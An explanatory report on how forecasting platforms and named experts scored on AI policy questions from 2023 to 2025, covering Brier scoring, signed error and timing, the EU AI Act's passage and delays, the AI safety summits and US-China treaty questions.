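# How forecasters fared on AI regulation and governance questions, 2023 to 2025

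## How forecasts of AI policy are made and scored

A forecast of AI policy is a probability that someone assigns to a government action on artificial intelligence, such as the passage of a bill or the repeal of an order. Between 2023 and 2025, the European Union adopted its AI Act, one US president issued an executive order on AI and the next revoked it, and California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another a year later. People on forecasting websites, and some experts, assigned probabilities to many such events in advance. Comparing those probabilities with what happened can show whether forecasters expected more or less government response to AI than occurred. No published study appears to score AI policy questions as a class, so the evidence has to be gathered from the pages of individual questions.

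Checking AI policy forecasts matters because estimates of the danger from AI often rest on an unstated guess about how governments will react. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people worried about an AI catastrophe and eleven skeptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six cited policy responses. One of them conceded that regulation had hardly figured in their original model. Among the worried participants, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 18% if a specified kind of AI regulation arrived by 2030, and about 28% if it did not.

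That ten-point gap does not measure what regulation would achieve, since a government might pass strict rules because AI had become alarming. The forecasts of regulation are more useful here. On whether governments would, by 2030, require AI models to be tested before release, the median worried participant said 80% and the median skeptic 10%. Participants spent only about ten minutes on each forecast, but 70 points is a very large gap for a near-term policy question. It is also surprising given what the two sides argued. Skeptics held that governments usually regulate effectively and that attention would grow with the danger, while the worried group answered that regulation tends to arrive years after the first problems.

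### From question to outcome

Most forecasts begin with a question of the form "Will X happen by date Y?" On Metaculus, one of the main sites, any user can propose a question, and moderators choose and edit the best ones. Each question has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can forecast, and an expected resolution date, when an administrator declares the answer. The administrator follows the resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the answer is Yes or No. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract, and they override any conflicting background text on the same page.

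Suppose the question is whether a country will enact a law before 1 January 2026 requiring licences for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). The question writer has to decide whether "enact" means a vote in parliament or a signature, whether compulsory registration counts as a licence, and what happens if a minister achieves the same result by decree. If the criteria mention only laws, a decree doesn't count and the question resolves No. Narrow criteria like these make No more likely, and someone who sees only the title and the outcome will conclude that the government did nothing.

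When a question can't be resolved as Yes, No or a value under its criteria, Metaculus resolves it as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. Forecasters receive no score in either case, so these questions don't count toward any track record.

While a question is open, each forecaster enters a probability, which stands until they change or withdraw it. The site combines these probabilities into a crowd forecast. Metaculus calls its version the community prediction and uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Outliers have little effect on a median. If three equally weighted forecasts are 20, 60 and 80%, the crowd forecast is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the highest forecast rose to 99%. Metaculus also hides the crowd forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few guesses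 don't anchor later ones.

### Platforms, markets and named experts

Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative are forecasting platforms, sites where people give probabilities that the site combines and later scores. Forecasters there don't trade, but compete for reputation and sometimes for prizes. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus tournaments gave people a reason to withhold information and to misreport their probabilities in the hope of a top place. Metaculus has since changed the rules. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a tournament score introduced in March 2024 makes honest forecasting essentially the best strategy, provided the tournament has enough independent questions.

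In a prediction market, the trading price of a contract serves as the probability. If a contract that pays one dollar when a bill becomes law sells for 30 cents, observers read the price as a 30% chance. Traders on Polymarket stake real money, while those on Manifold mostly use play money. Manifold's markets also depend heavily on their creators. In one, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the creator promised not to trade but wrote that, without a clear result, the market would resolve to the creator's own "subjective credence". The price in such a market is partly a forecast of one person's opinion. A price can also rest on very few trades, so it helps to check how many people took part before relying on the probability.

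Named experts make their predictions in essays, interviews and surveys, often with no number, deadline or resolution criteria. A prediction such as "Congress will have to act soon" cannot be scored. Metaculus keeps pages that record public figures' predictions with their sources and dates and link them to related questions, but a linked question may not match what the person predicted. Experts also choose which predictions to make. Unlike a crowd forecast of 35%, an expert's prediction usually comes with reasons, so a reader can see which belief was wrong when it fails.

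Evidence on which forecasters do best comes mostly from questions about AI capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closest to how often things happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical tournaments, underestimated progress the most. This ranking should not be assumed to hold for legislation, because superforecasters earned their name on political questions, and a bill, unlike a test score, depends on political decisions such as whether a governor signs it.

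### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy on a yes/no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, write it as

b = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a constant 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens scores 0.3², or 0.09.

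Good Judgment Open uses an older form of the Brier score that adds the squared errors on both answers. Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023) gives the example of a 70% forecast of rain on a day when it rains. The errors on "rain" and "no rain" each contribute 0.09, for a total of 0.18. On a yes/no question, the older form always gives double the score of the simpler formula, so a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5, and a Good Judgment Open score has to be halved before the two can be compared. Summing makes more sense when a question has several possible answers, as in the example of four competing vaccines in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. Some writers sum and then halve, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) does for a football match.

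Squaring the error may look arbitrary, but it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bill has probability p of passing and reports f. The score the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p, so reporting anything other than one's real belief makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call such a rule proper. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because someone who believed a bill had a 30% chance of passing would get the best expected score by reporting 0%.

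Even a forecaster who gives the true probability, p, has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. A Brier score therefore reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. This matters a great deal for legislation, because most bills fail. If one bill in ten passes, someone who says 10% every time will average 0.09 while knowing only the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before.

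The same arithmetic applies to a dispute over Metaculus's record on AI. Critics had described its crowd as close to chance on yes/no questions. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus scored the crowd on all 64 resolved yes/no AI questions and got an average Brier score of 0.207. They pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do worse than that, on average, on events whose true probability lies between about 30 and 70%. The reply is fair, though 0.207 is still a modest improvement on the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The 64 questions mixed legislation with AI capabilities, company strategy and hardware, so the average doesn't measure how the crowd did on laws alone. It also isn't comparable with the 0.086 that Kučinskas and his co-authors report for superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters,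 because that figure comes from other questions and is adjusted for difficulty.

Metaculus ranks its own users by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus, a 99% forecast that fails scores −4.6 and a 99.9% forecast that fails scores −6.9, whereas the Brier penalties are nearly identical at 0.98 and 0.998. Leaderboard scores from different sites therefore can't be compared directly, but anyone can compare the underlying probabilities by computing Brier scores from them.

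### Signed error

Squaring a forecast's error removes its direction. A forecaster who gave 80% to a bill that failed and one who gave 20% to a bill that passed both score 0.64, although the first overestimated the chance of government action and the second underestimated it. Signed error, which is the probability minus the outcome, keeps the direction. It is +0.8 for the failed bill and −0.8 for the one that passed. A positive average over many questions means that forecasters over-predicted government response.

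The signed error (forecast minus outcome) shows whether forecasters overestimated government constraints on AI only if Yes always means more constraint, and on some questions it means less. In an invented example, a crowd gives a 70% chance that a government will repeal its AI licensing rule by June, and the repeal happens. The crowd overestimated constraint, because it gave the rule a 30% chance of surviving. But the signed error is 0.7 − 1, or −0.3, which would normally indicate an underestimate. If the question is reworded so that Yes means the rule stays, the forecast becomes 30%, the outcome becomes 0 and the signed error becomes +0.3. The Brier score is 0.09 with either wording.

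Five invented bills, each of which would restrict AI, show how the two measures work together.

| Bill | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Passed | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| B | 30% | Failed | +0.30 | 0.09 |
| C | 20% | Passed | −0.80 | 0.64 |
| D | 10% | Failed | +0.10 | 0.01 |
| E | 10% | Failed | +0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average | 30% | 40% passed | −0.10 | 0.158 |

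The forecasters' Brier score was 0.158, well below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score (lower is better). On average they gave the bills a 30% chance of passing, and 40% passed, so they underestimated the passage rate by 10 percentage points.

Bill C accounts for more than the whole shortfall. Without it, the mean forecast is 32.5%, a quarter of the bills pass, and the same forecasters have over-predicted response by 7.5 points. One upset can reverse the result in a small sample, which is a reason to examine each case before averaging. Signed error also does not measure skill. A forecaster who gave all five bills a 40% chance would have an average signed error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24 without distinguishing the bills that passed from those that failed.

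More elaborate methods split a Brier score into parts such as calibration. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, caution that the standard versions assume repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain or no rain. Policy questions differ in subject and time horizon.

### When the forecast was made

A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the event or deadline it concerns, and it can greatly change the score. Suppose a question opens twelve months before a legislature passes an AI bill. The crowd forecast stands at 40% for eight months, at 65% for the three months after a committee vote, and at 97% for the last month, when the final vote is a formality. The crowd's last forecast gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0009, but by then anybody who followed the news could have made the same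 forecast. Its forecast in the first eight months scores 0.36.

One remedy is to average the score over the life of the question, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. Metaculus used this method for its 64 AI questions. In the invented case it gives 0.27, slightly worse than saying 50% all year. The post *exploring metaculus community predictions* also favors this method, which amounts to taking the score at a randomly chosen moment, because it contains more information. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* discusses the Good Judgment Project's motto, "See the Future Sooner", and finds that existing measures usually fail to capture timing as intended. A dated probability from early or midway through a question's life is far more useful for judging foresight about governments than the final one.

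Deadlines cause a different problem, because a question on whether a law will pass by 31 December depends on both whether it passes and how soon. Suppose Anna thinks the law has a 90% chance of passing eventually, but only a one-in-three chance of meeting the deadline if it passes. Ben thinks the law has a 30% chance and will pass this year if it passes at all. Both enter 30%. The law passes the following February, so the question resolves No and both have a signed error of +0.3, which makes it look as though they expected too much of government. Anna was right that the law would pass and roughly right about the timing, but she gets the same score as Ben, who thought it probably would not pass.

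The probability that a law will pass by a deadline also falls as the deadline nears, even without any news, because less time remains. A forecast of 5% in late December for a year-end deadline may therefore be a poor guide to whether the forecaster thinks the law will eventually pass.

Questions with a deadline can also resolve Yes earlier than they can resolve No. In Metaculus's example, a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes at any time, but it can't resolve No until 2030. The same is true of questions on whether a law will pass by a certain date. A sample of only the resolved questions, taken while others from the same batch are still open, will therefore overrepresent laws that passed and make forecasters look more doubtful of government action than they were.

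## The EU AI Act: passage, content and timing

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Forecasters had to track a series of steps, so they could correctly predict that the law would pass but still get nearly every date wrong.

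The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. To become law, it needed approval from both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Parliament and the Council each settle their own position, negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues, and then vote on it.

| Date | Step | What still had to happen |
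|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating mandate | Trilogues |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | Drafting of the final text |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the Act | Language check, Council vote |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts the Act | Signature |
| 13 June 2024 | The presidents of Parliament and the Council sign | Publication |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU's Official Journal publishes the Act | A 20-day wait |
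| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Duties begin in stages |

### Whether and when it would pass

Eight months after the Commission's proposal, the Metaculus question *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) asked for a date instead of a yes or no. Each forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates, and the crowd's median is the date with half of the probability on either side. The outcome doesn't depend on a single deadline, which avoids some of the problems with "by 31 December" questions.

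Fifty-five people took part. Their last median was 30 May 2024, nine days after the Council's vote on 21 May, which Metaculus recorded as the answer. By the time of that last median, the question had been open for 29 months, Parliament had already voted, and little remained except the Council's approval, so an early median would be much more informative. Metaculus based one of its own scores on forecasts as of 23 December 2021, two days after the question opened, when ChatGPT did not exist and neither Parliament nor the Council had agreed a position. The closing median doesn't show whether the crowd of 2021 expected a law in 2023, 2024 or much later, so it shouldn't be counted as an early forecast.

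Laura Caroli, a parliamentary assistant who led the technical negotiations, gave a public timetable at the CES trade show in January 2023 that offers some idea of what well-placed people expected. According to AI Business' *EU's AI Act Agreement Expected by March, CES Speaker Reveals*, she said that Parliament was striving to vote by March and that the law should win approval by the end of the year. Parliament adopted its mandate in June, nearly three months later than the first date, and the Council gave its final approval the following May, nearly five months later than the second.

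The crowd made the opposite mistake on a much narrower question. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) opened on 3 June 2023 with a deadline of 16 June. Thirty-three forecasters gave Yes a 62% chance, and Parliament endorsed the mandate on 14 June. The signed error was −0.38 and the Brier score was 0.144.

A forecast of 62% showed a lot of doubt about a vote less than two weeks away. Parliament's two lead committees had already backed the draft in May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, and the full Parliament was due to vote in its session of 12 to 15 June. The 62% was typical of the crowd's forecasts, since Metaculus gave the crowd a baseline score of 36.6 over the life of the question, which is what a constant forecast of about 64% would earn. Parliament voted 499 to 28 in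 favor, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. Forecasters may have worried more about a postponement than a defeat, because a vote in July would also have resolved the question No.

By autumn 2023, the European elections of June 2024 had become the main deadline. The law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) that Spain, which then chaired the Council, still wanted full agreement by the end of 2023. The firm warned that adoption might slip into 2024.

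In early November, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament and a close participant in the talks, saw "a 50-50 chance" that the Act would pass before the elections, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* (2023). More than 100 lines of text were still unresolved. Zenner thought the law might have to wait until early 2025 if negotiators did not finish within weeks. The next trilogue, on 6 December, was almost a hard deadline because translators and the lawyers who check each language version needed months before a final vote.

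The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and the Council adopted the Act about two weeks before the elections. Zenner's forecast therefore has a signed error of −0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25. It is a rare expert forecast with both a probability and a deadline. In the reported remarks, Zenner expected a missed deadline to delay the law and did not predict that it would fail.

### What it would contain

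Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Parliament's committees had included rules for them in the draft mandate of May 2023. On 10 October, three Metaculus users asked whether the final law would include such rules (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*). Ninety-two people made forecasts, and the crowd's final probability was 99%. The question resolved Yes on 12 July 2024, the day the Official Journal published the text.

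The question closed at 99%, when anyone could already read the agreed text. November 2023 was a better test of foresight, because France, Germany and Italy were then opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) describes a month of stalled negotiations, with exceptions for law enforcement and national security as another major obstacle. The closing forecast doesn't show whether the crowd stayed at 90% through those weeks, which would have been good judgment, or was at 40%, which would have overestimated the three governments' influence. The question therefore offers no evidence that forecasters foresaw the Act's content.

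Zenner's remarks are more useful here, although they included no probability. In early November, Zenner said that negotiators had agreed on a "two-tiered approach" to foundation models, with "very basic obligations". Morgan Lewis had listed the subject as still open in October, and the agreement nearly collapsed in the dispute that followed. But the final law kept the two-tier structure Zenner had described. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release, all general-purpose models must meet transparency requirements, which include publishing summaries of their training content. Developers of more powerful models that could pose systemic risks must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report incidents.

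A yes/no question about a law's content also can't measure how strict the rules are. Judged by its title, the Metaculus question would still have resolved Yes if negotiators had kept the transparency requirements and dropped the second tier entirely. The governments that objected in November were arguing mainly over how much to require and whether to make it binding. A forecaster could have correctly predicted Yes and still been badly wrong about what developers would have to do.

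Question wording caused a different difficulty on Manifold. In *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, traders bet on whether an agency to oversee the Act would be announced before 2025. A copy of the page stored in September 2024 shows them at 32%, and the market resolved Yes the following January, for a nominal signed error of −0.68. But only five people traded, and the outcome depended on what counted as an agency. The market's description quoted a think tank that wanted an AI agency with its own staff and legal personality. The EU instead made a smaller institutional change, creating an AI Office inside the Commission. The market's creator presumably accepted the office as an agency, but a trader who bet on No could reasonably have expected the opposite ruling. The 32% is therefore weak evidence that people underestimated the EU.

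### Adoption and publication

The remaining question in this group, Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), concerned a later step. It opened on 22 December 2023, two weeks after the political agreement, and asked whether the Act would appear in the Official Journal before 25 May 2024. The Act did not appear before that date. The crowd's final forecast was 16%, giving a signed error of +0.16 and a Brier score of 0.026. Forty people took part, compared with an average of 156 for the site's older questions.

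The site's leaderboard suggests that earlier forecasts were much worse. Good Judgment Open ranks people by relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster's score with the median participant's, so a negative number is better than the median. The best forecaster on this question got −0.978. Since Brier scores can't fall below zero, the median participant must have averaged at least 0.978 on the site's 0-to-2 scale, or 0.489 on the 0-to-1 scale. Someone who gave the wrong outcome a 70% chance every day would have scored about that.

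The scores suggest that for much of the five months the typical participant thought publication by 25 May was likely, and lowered their forecast late. No dated forecast confirms this. If this is right, the average signed error over the question's life was at least +0.49, a large over-prediction that can't be seen from the respectable 16% at the close.

The negotiators had not agreed on a text in December, although forecasters had some reason to think that most of the work was over. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, pointed out that they had settled the last disputes only at the level of principles, contrary to usual practice. Officials spent the following weeks turning those principles into articles. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, while lawyers were still checking the wording in the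 EU's languages. The Council voted ten weeks later.

Even after that vote, people close to the process expected the remaining steps to take less time than they did. The Council's press release of 21 May, reprinted by Scoop (2024), said the Act would be published "in the coming days". Journalists accepted this timeline, as in TNW's *EU's AI Act set to enter force next month* (2024). The law firm Sidley, in *One Step Closer* (2024), was more cautious and expected signature and publication "in the coming weeks". Publication took 52 days, and the Act entered into force on 1 August instead of in June.

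Whether a forecast appears too high or too low depends on which step the question uses. Suppose someone in January 2024 thought there was a 70% chance that the EU would be finished with the Act by 25 May. If the question is about adoption by the Council, the answer is Yes and the signed error is −0.3. If it is about publication, the answer is No and the error is +0.7. Metaculus used both steps, resolving its question on passage at the Council's vote and its question on foundation models on the day of publication.

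Adoption is the better measure of whether governments respond to AI, since no political decision remained after 21 May. Publication matters more to companies because it determines when their duties begin to apply.

The table collects the forecasts discussed so far.

| Question | Forecast | When | Outcome | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's mandate before 16 June 2023 | 62% | June 2023 | Yes | −0.38 | 0.144 |
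| Passage before the June 2024 elections (Zenner) | 50% | November 2023 | Yes | −0.50 | 0.250 |
| Rules for foundation models | 99% | At the close | Yes | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Publication before 25 May 2024 | 16% | At the close | No | +0.16 | 0.026 |
| New EU agency before 2025 (five traders) | 32% | By September 2024 | Yes | −0.68 | 0.462 |
| Date of passage | 30 May 2024 | At the close | 21 May 2024 | Nine days late | Not applicable |

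The mandate question and Zenner's estimate are the most informative rows, because both forecasts were made while the outcome was still somewhat uncertain. Both underestimated the chance that politicians would meet a deadline. The publication question is evidence of the opposite error, and strong evidence if the reconstruction from the leaderboard is correct. Forecasters may have trusted the political timetable too little and the administrative one too much. Three cases are too few to establish that, but a forecaster could easily apply the distinction to the next EU law.

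### Delay and enforcement

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties were phased in. Under the schedule that Parliament announced, the bans would apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after 12 and most other provisions after 24. Traders on one Manifold market gave a 20% chance that all member states would have implemented the Act before the end of 2024. That estimate was high, given that even the bans did not take effect until February 2025.

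The duties for high-risk systems were the largest group still to come. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* explains that key elements would not be ready in time. National governments were late too. Forkast reports that by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities to supervise compliance with the Act.

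The Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. On 17 November 2025, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the Commission was expected to propose delaying key parts of the Act by a year. The proposal followed that month. It could not itself suspend the existing dates, so Parliament and the Council had to pass the amendments before 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk duties would otherwise begin. According to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, it was uncertain whether they would do so in time. If they didn't, regulators could in theory pursue companies for breaches that a later law would then pardon.

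The Omnibus entered into force six days before the 2 August deadline. Parliament adopted it in June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the final act to 8 July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* puts publication on 24 July and entry into force on 27 July. Even with a hard deadline close, publication came 25 days after the Council's vote. A forecaster who had learned from 2024 would have expected a lag of weeks and still had good reason to worry that the Omnibus would miss the deadline.

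High-risk duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Duties for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The expectation of a year-long delay was right for products and four months short for uses such as hiring. Neither that expectation nor CADE's warning came with a probability. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, had also predicted soft implementation.

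A question on the Omnibus would need its sign reversed, because delay loosens the rules. The coding would still be rough, since the amendments also tightened parts of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of how well chatbots know the Act, lists nudifier systems, which produce fake nude images of people, as one of the new prohibitions.

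Critics disagree about how big a concession the delay was. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, since they mainly bought time. Caroli, who had given the optimistic timetable in 2023, sees a bigger concession. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Caroli points out that a hiring system already on the market before 2 December 2027 may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless its maker substantially alters it. On that reading, companies have a reason to launch early.

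Scores based on passage, such as those from a question about the Council's vote, do not measure whether forecasters correctly predicted when the Act's duties would apply. A forecaster who predicted in 2023 that the EU would adopt a comprehensive AI law was right, but would have been wrong to infer from adoption that employers' hiring software would face the Act's full duties by August 2026.

Manifold also had small markets related to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act relies on a Code of Practice that describes how developers of these models can comply. *Will the US Government issue a statement criticising the Code of Practice* stood at 69% with 29 traders during 2025, but a Yes would not mean any new constraint on AI. *When will the third draft of the EU AI Act Codes* shows 99% on the correct date range, but that figure dates from after the draft appeared on 11 March 2025.

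Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* covers any publicly announced formal action during 2026 against a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The bar is low, because a formal request for information would count, as would a fine or an order to withdraw a model. The price was 63% on a copy of the page stored in May 2026, with only 11 traders.

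On 24 November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarized reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. If these were formal requests under the Act, the market should resolve Yes when it closes on 31 December, even if the Commission takes no further action, and the 63% probability would have a signed error of −0.37. If the market's creator decides that they were informal, and nothing else that qualifies happens before the close, the error would be +0.63. Several civil society groups, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers, have urged EU leaders to follow the requests with stronger measures, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

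## AI safety summits and safety institutes

The EU's law had a published text and fixed dates, but international work on AI in the same period mostly produced declarations, voluntary pledges and new government offices. People writing forecasting questions therefore had to decide what counted as a commitment, or as the end of an institution. That decision determined the answer to at least one question, and probably to another.

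### What the summits produced

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It produced a consensus statement, a panel of experts to study AI risks and a promise to meet again in six months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* reports that governments and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, also agreed to a plan for agencies from ten countries and the EU to test new models before and after release.

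Sixteen developers, including Amazon, Google and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each framework would define a level of risk that the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it (AI Security Institute, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*). Governments issued a separate statement, which created no duties for developers (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024).

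France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, fifteen months after the UK started the series, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* treats the new name as a break with the first two summits. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration. China was one of them, as MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) reported. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, and CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* stresses that their reasons were very different. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, while US Vice President JD Vance wanted governments to put growth ahead of safety.

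### "Concrete and meaningful" commitments

In October 2023, Metaculus launched the *Effective Institutions Project*, a series of 11 questions, with a research group of the same name that tries to get powerful institutions to make better decisions. One question was whether top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit would make "concrete and meaningful commitments to advance AI safety". Forty-three people made forecasts, and the question resolved No.

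That answer is hard to reconcile with what people wrote about the summit. Even Time's headline, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, used one of the question's two adjectives. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists the Bletchley Declaration and the international scientific report on AI safety among the summits' early achievements. Leading developers also promised to let governments test models before release, which on any ordinary reading looks like a commitment to advance AI safety.

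There is still a case for the No, because the testing plan was voluntary and Time found few details of how governments would get access to the models. An administrator who thought "concrete" required a specific duty with a date could reasonably have rejected the plan. The title also leaves open which institutions had to act and how many. The No therefore probably reflects a strict, though not necessarily bad, standard more than a lack of results at the summit.

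Without a dated probability, we cannot calculate how far forecasters were too high or too low on this question. Even with one, the direction of the error would depend on whether the administrator accepted the testing plan.

On 26 October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* predicted that the summit would not deliver a new international regulatory framework but could be an important first step. The first part was correct, but the second is too vague to score. Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, was more pessimistic, writing in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* that the summit was unlikely to lead to any meaningful or long-lasting international commitments.

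McBride's prediction looked too pessimistic in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed safety pledges in Seoul, but more accurate in February 2025, when two of the most important governments refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris. The companies did keep their pledges to some extent. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford welcomed new safety policies from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and asked where the policy was from Mistral, France's leading developer.

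### The G7 code of conduct

Just before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima process (Taylor Wessing, 2023). In *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance*, RyanBeck (2023) asked how many of the companies that had published safety policies for Bletchley would say before 2025 that they intended to follow the code. The question opened on 11 December 2023, drew 15 forecasters and resolved at one company.

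A copy of the Metaculus page from just after the question closed on 31 December 2024 shows that the crowd gave a 99% probability to one company and 0.1% to each number from two to six. The forecast for "one" has a signed error of −0.01 and a Brier score of 0.0001. The companies had already made their statements by then, so the score doesn't measure foresight.

The company that counted was probably Anthropic. Its *Policy Recap Q4 2023* expressed support for the code, "which will inform our development and deployment practices". If so, the first endorsement came at about the time the question opened, and the main uncertainty was whether any other company would follow during 2024.

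The count of one also depended on how the administrator interpreted the question. A strict administrator might have answered zero, on the grounds that letting a code "inform" one's practices falls short of intending to abide by it. A lenient one might have counted more companies after Seoul, because the UK government mentioned the Hiroshima code among developers' existing commitments when it announced the new ones. A high count would have shown that companies were cooperative. The governments had finished their part before the question opened, so a low count doesn't show that they did less than people expected.

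### A treaty between the United States and China

The crowd did much better on a question about treaties, a harder kind of agreement, though the question was easy to forecast. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) opened on 12 March 2024 with a separate answer for each of several years. A treaty counted only if it controlled or monitored AI development. The answer for 2025 was No.

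In October 2024 the Metaculus crowd gave the 2025 option a 1% probability, for a signed error of +0.01 and a Brier score of 0.0001. The crowd's baseline score was 98.2, the same as for a constant forecast of about 1.2%, so forecasters must have stayed close to 1% for most of the time the question was open.

The label "2025" is a little misleading, because Metaculus resolved that part on 1 January 2025, too early to count a treaty concluded during that year. Forecasters had to judge whether two rival powers would negotiate and join a treaty in less than ten months, and anyone who knew how long treaties usually take would have put the probability at almost zero. The crowd deserves credit for the result, but averaging it with forecasts of closely contested bills would make the whole record look more accurate than it was.

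Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be* was a nearly identical question about signing a treaty instead of being party to one. Its 19 forecasters also gave 1% for 2025, but 35% for 2030, compared with 20% on the first question in October 2024. Some gap makes sense, because a country isn't party to a treaty that its president signs but the Senate never approves. With so few forecasters, though, the difference could also come from who happened to answer each question.

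A third version of the question on Metaculus made the forecast of a treaty conditional on whether the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale. Eleven people put the chance of a treaty at 1% if that happened and 5% if it didn't. It happened and no treaty followed, so the 1% forecast counted and Metaculus annulled the other.

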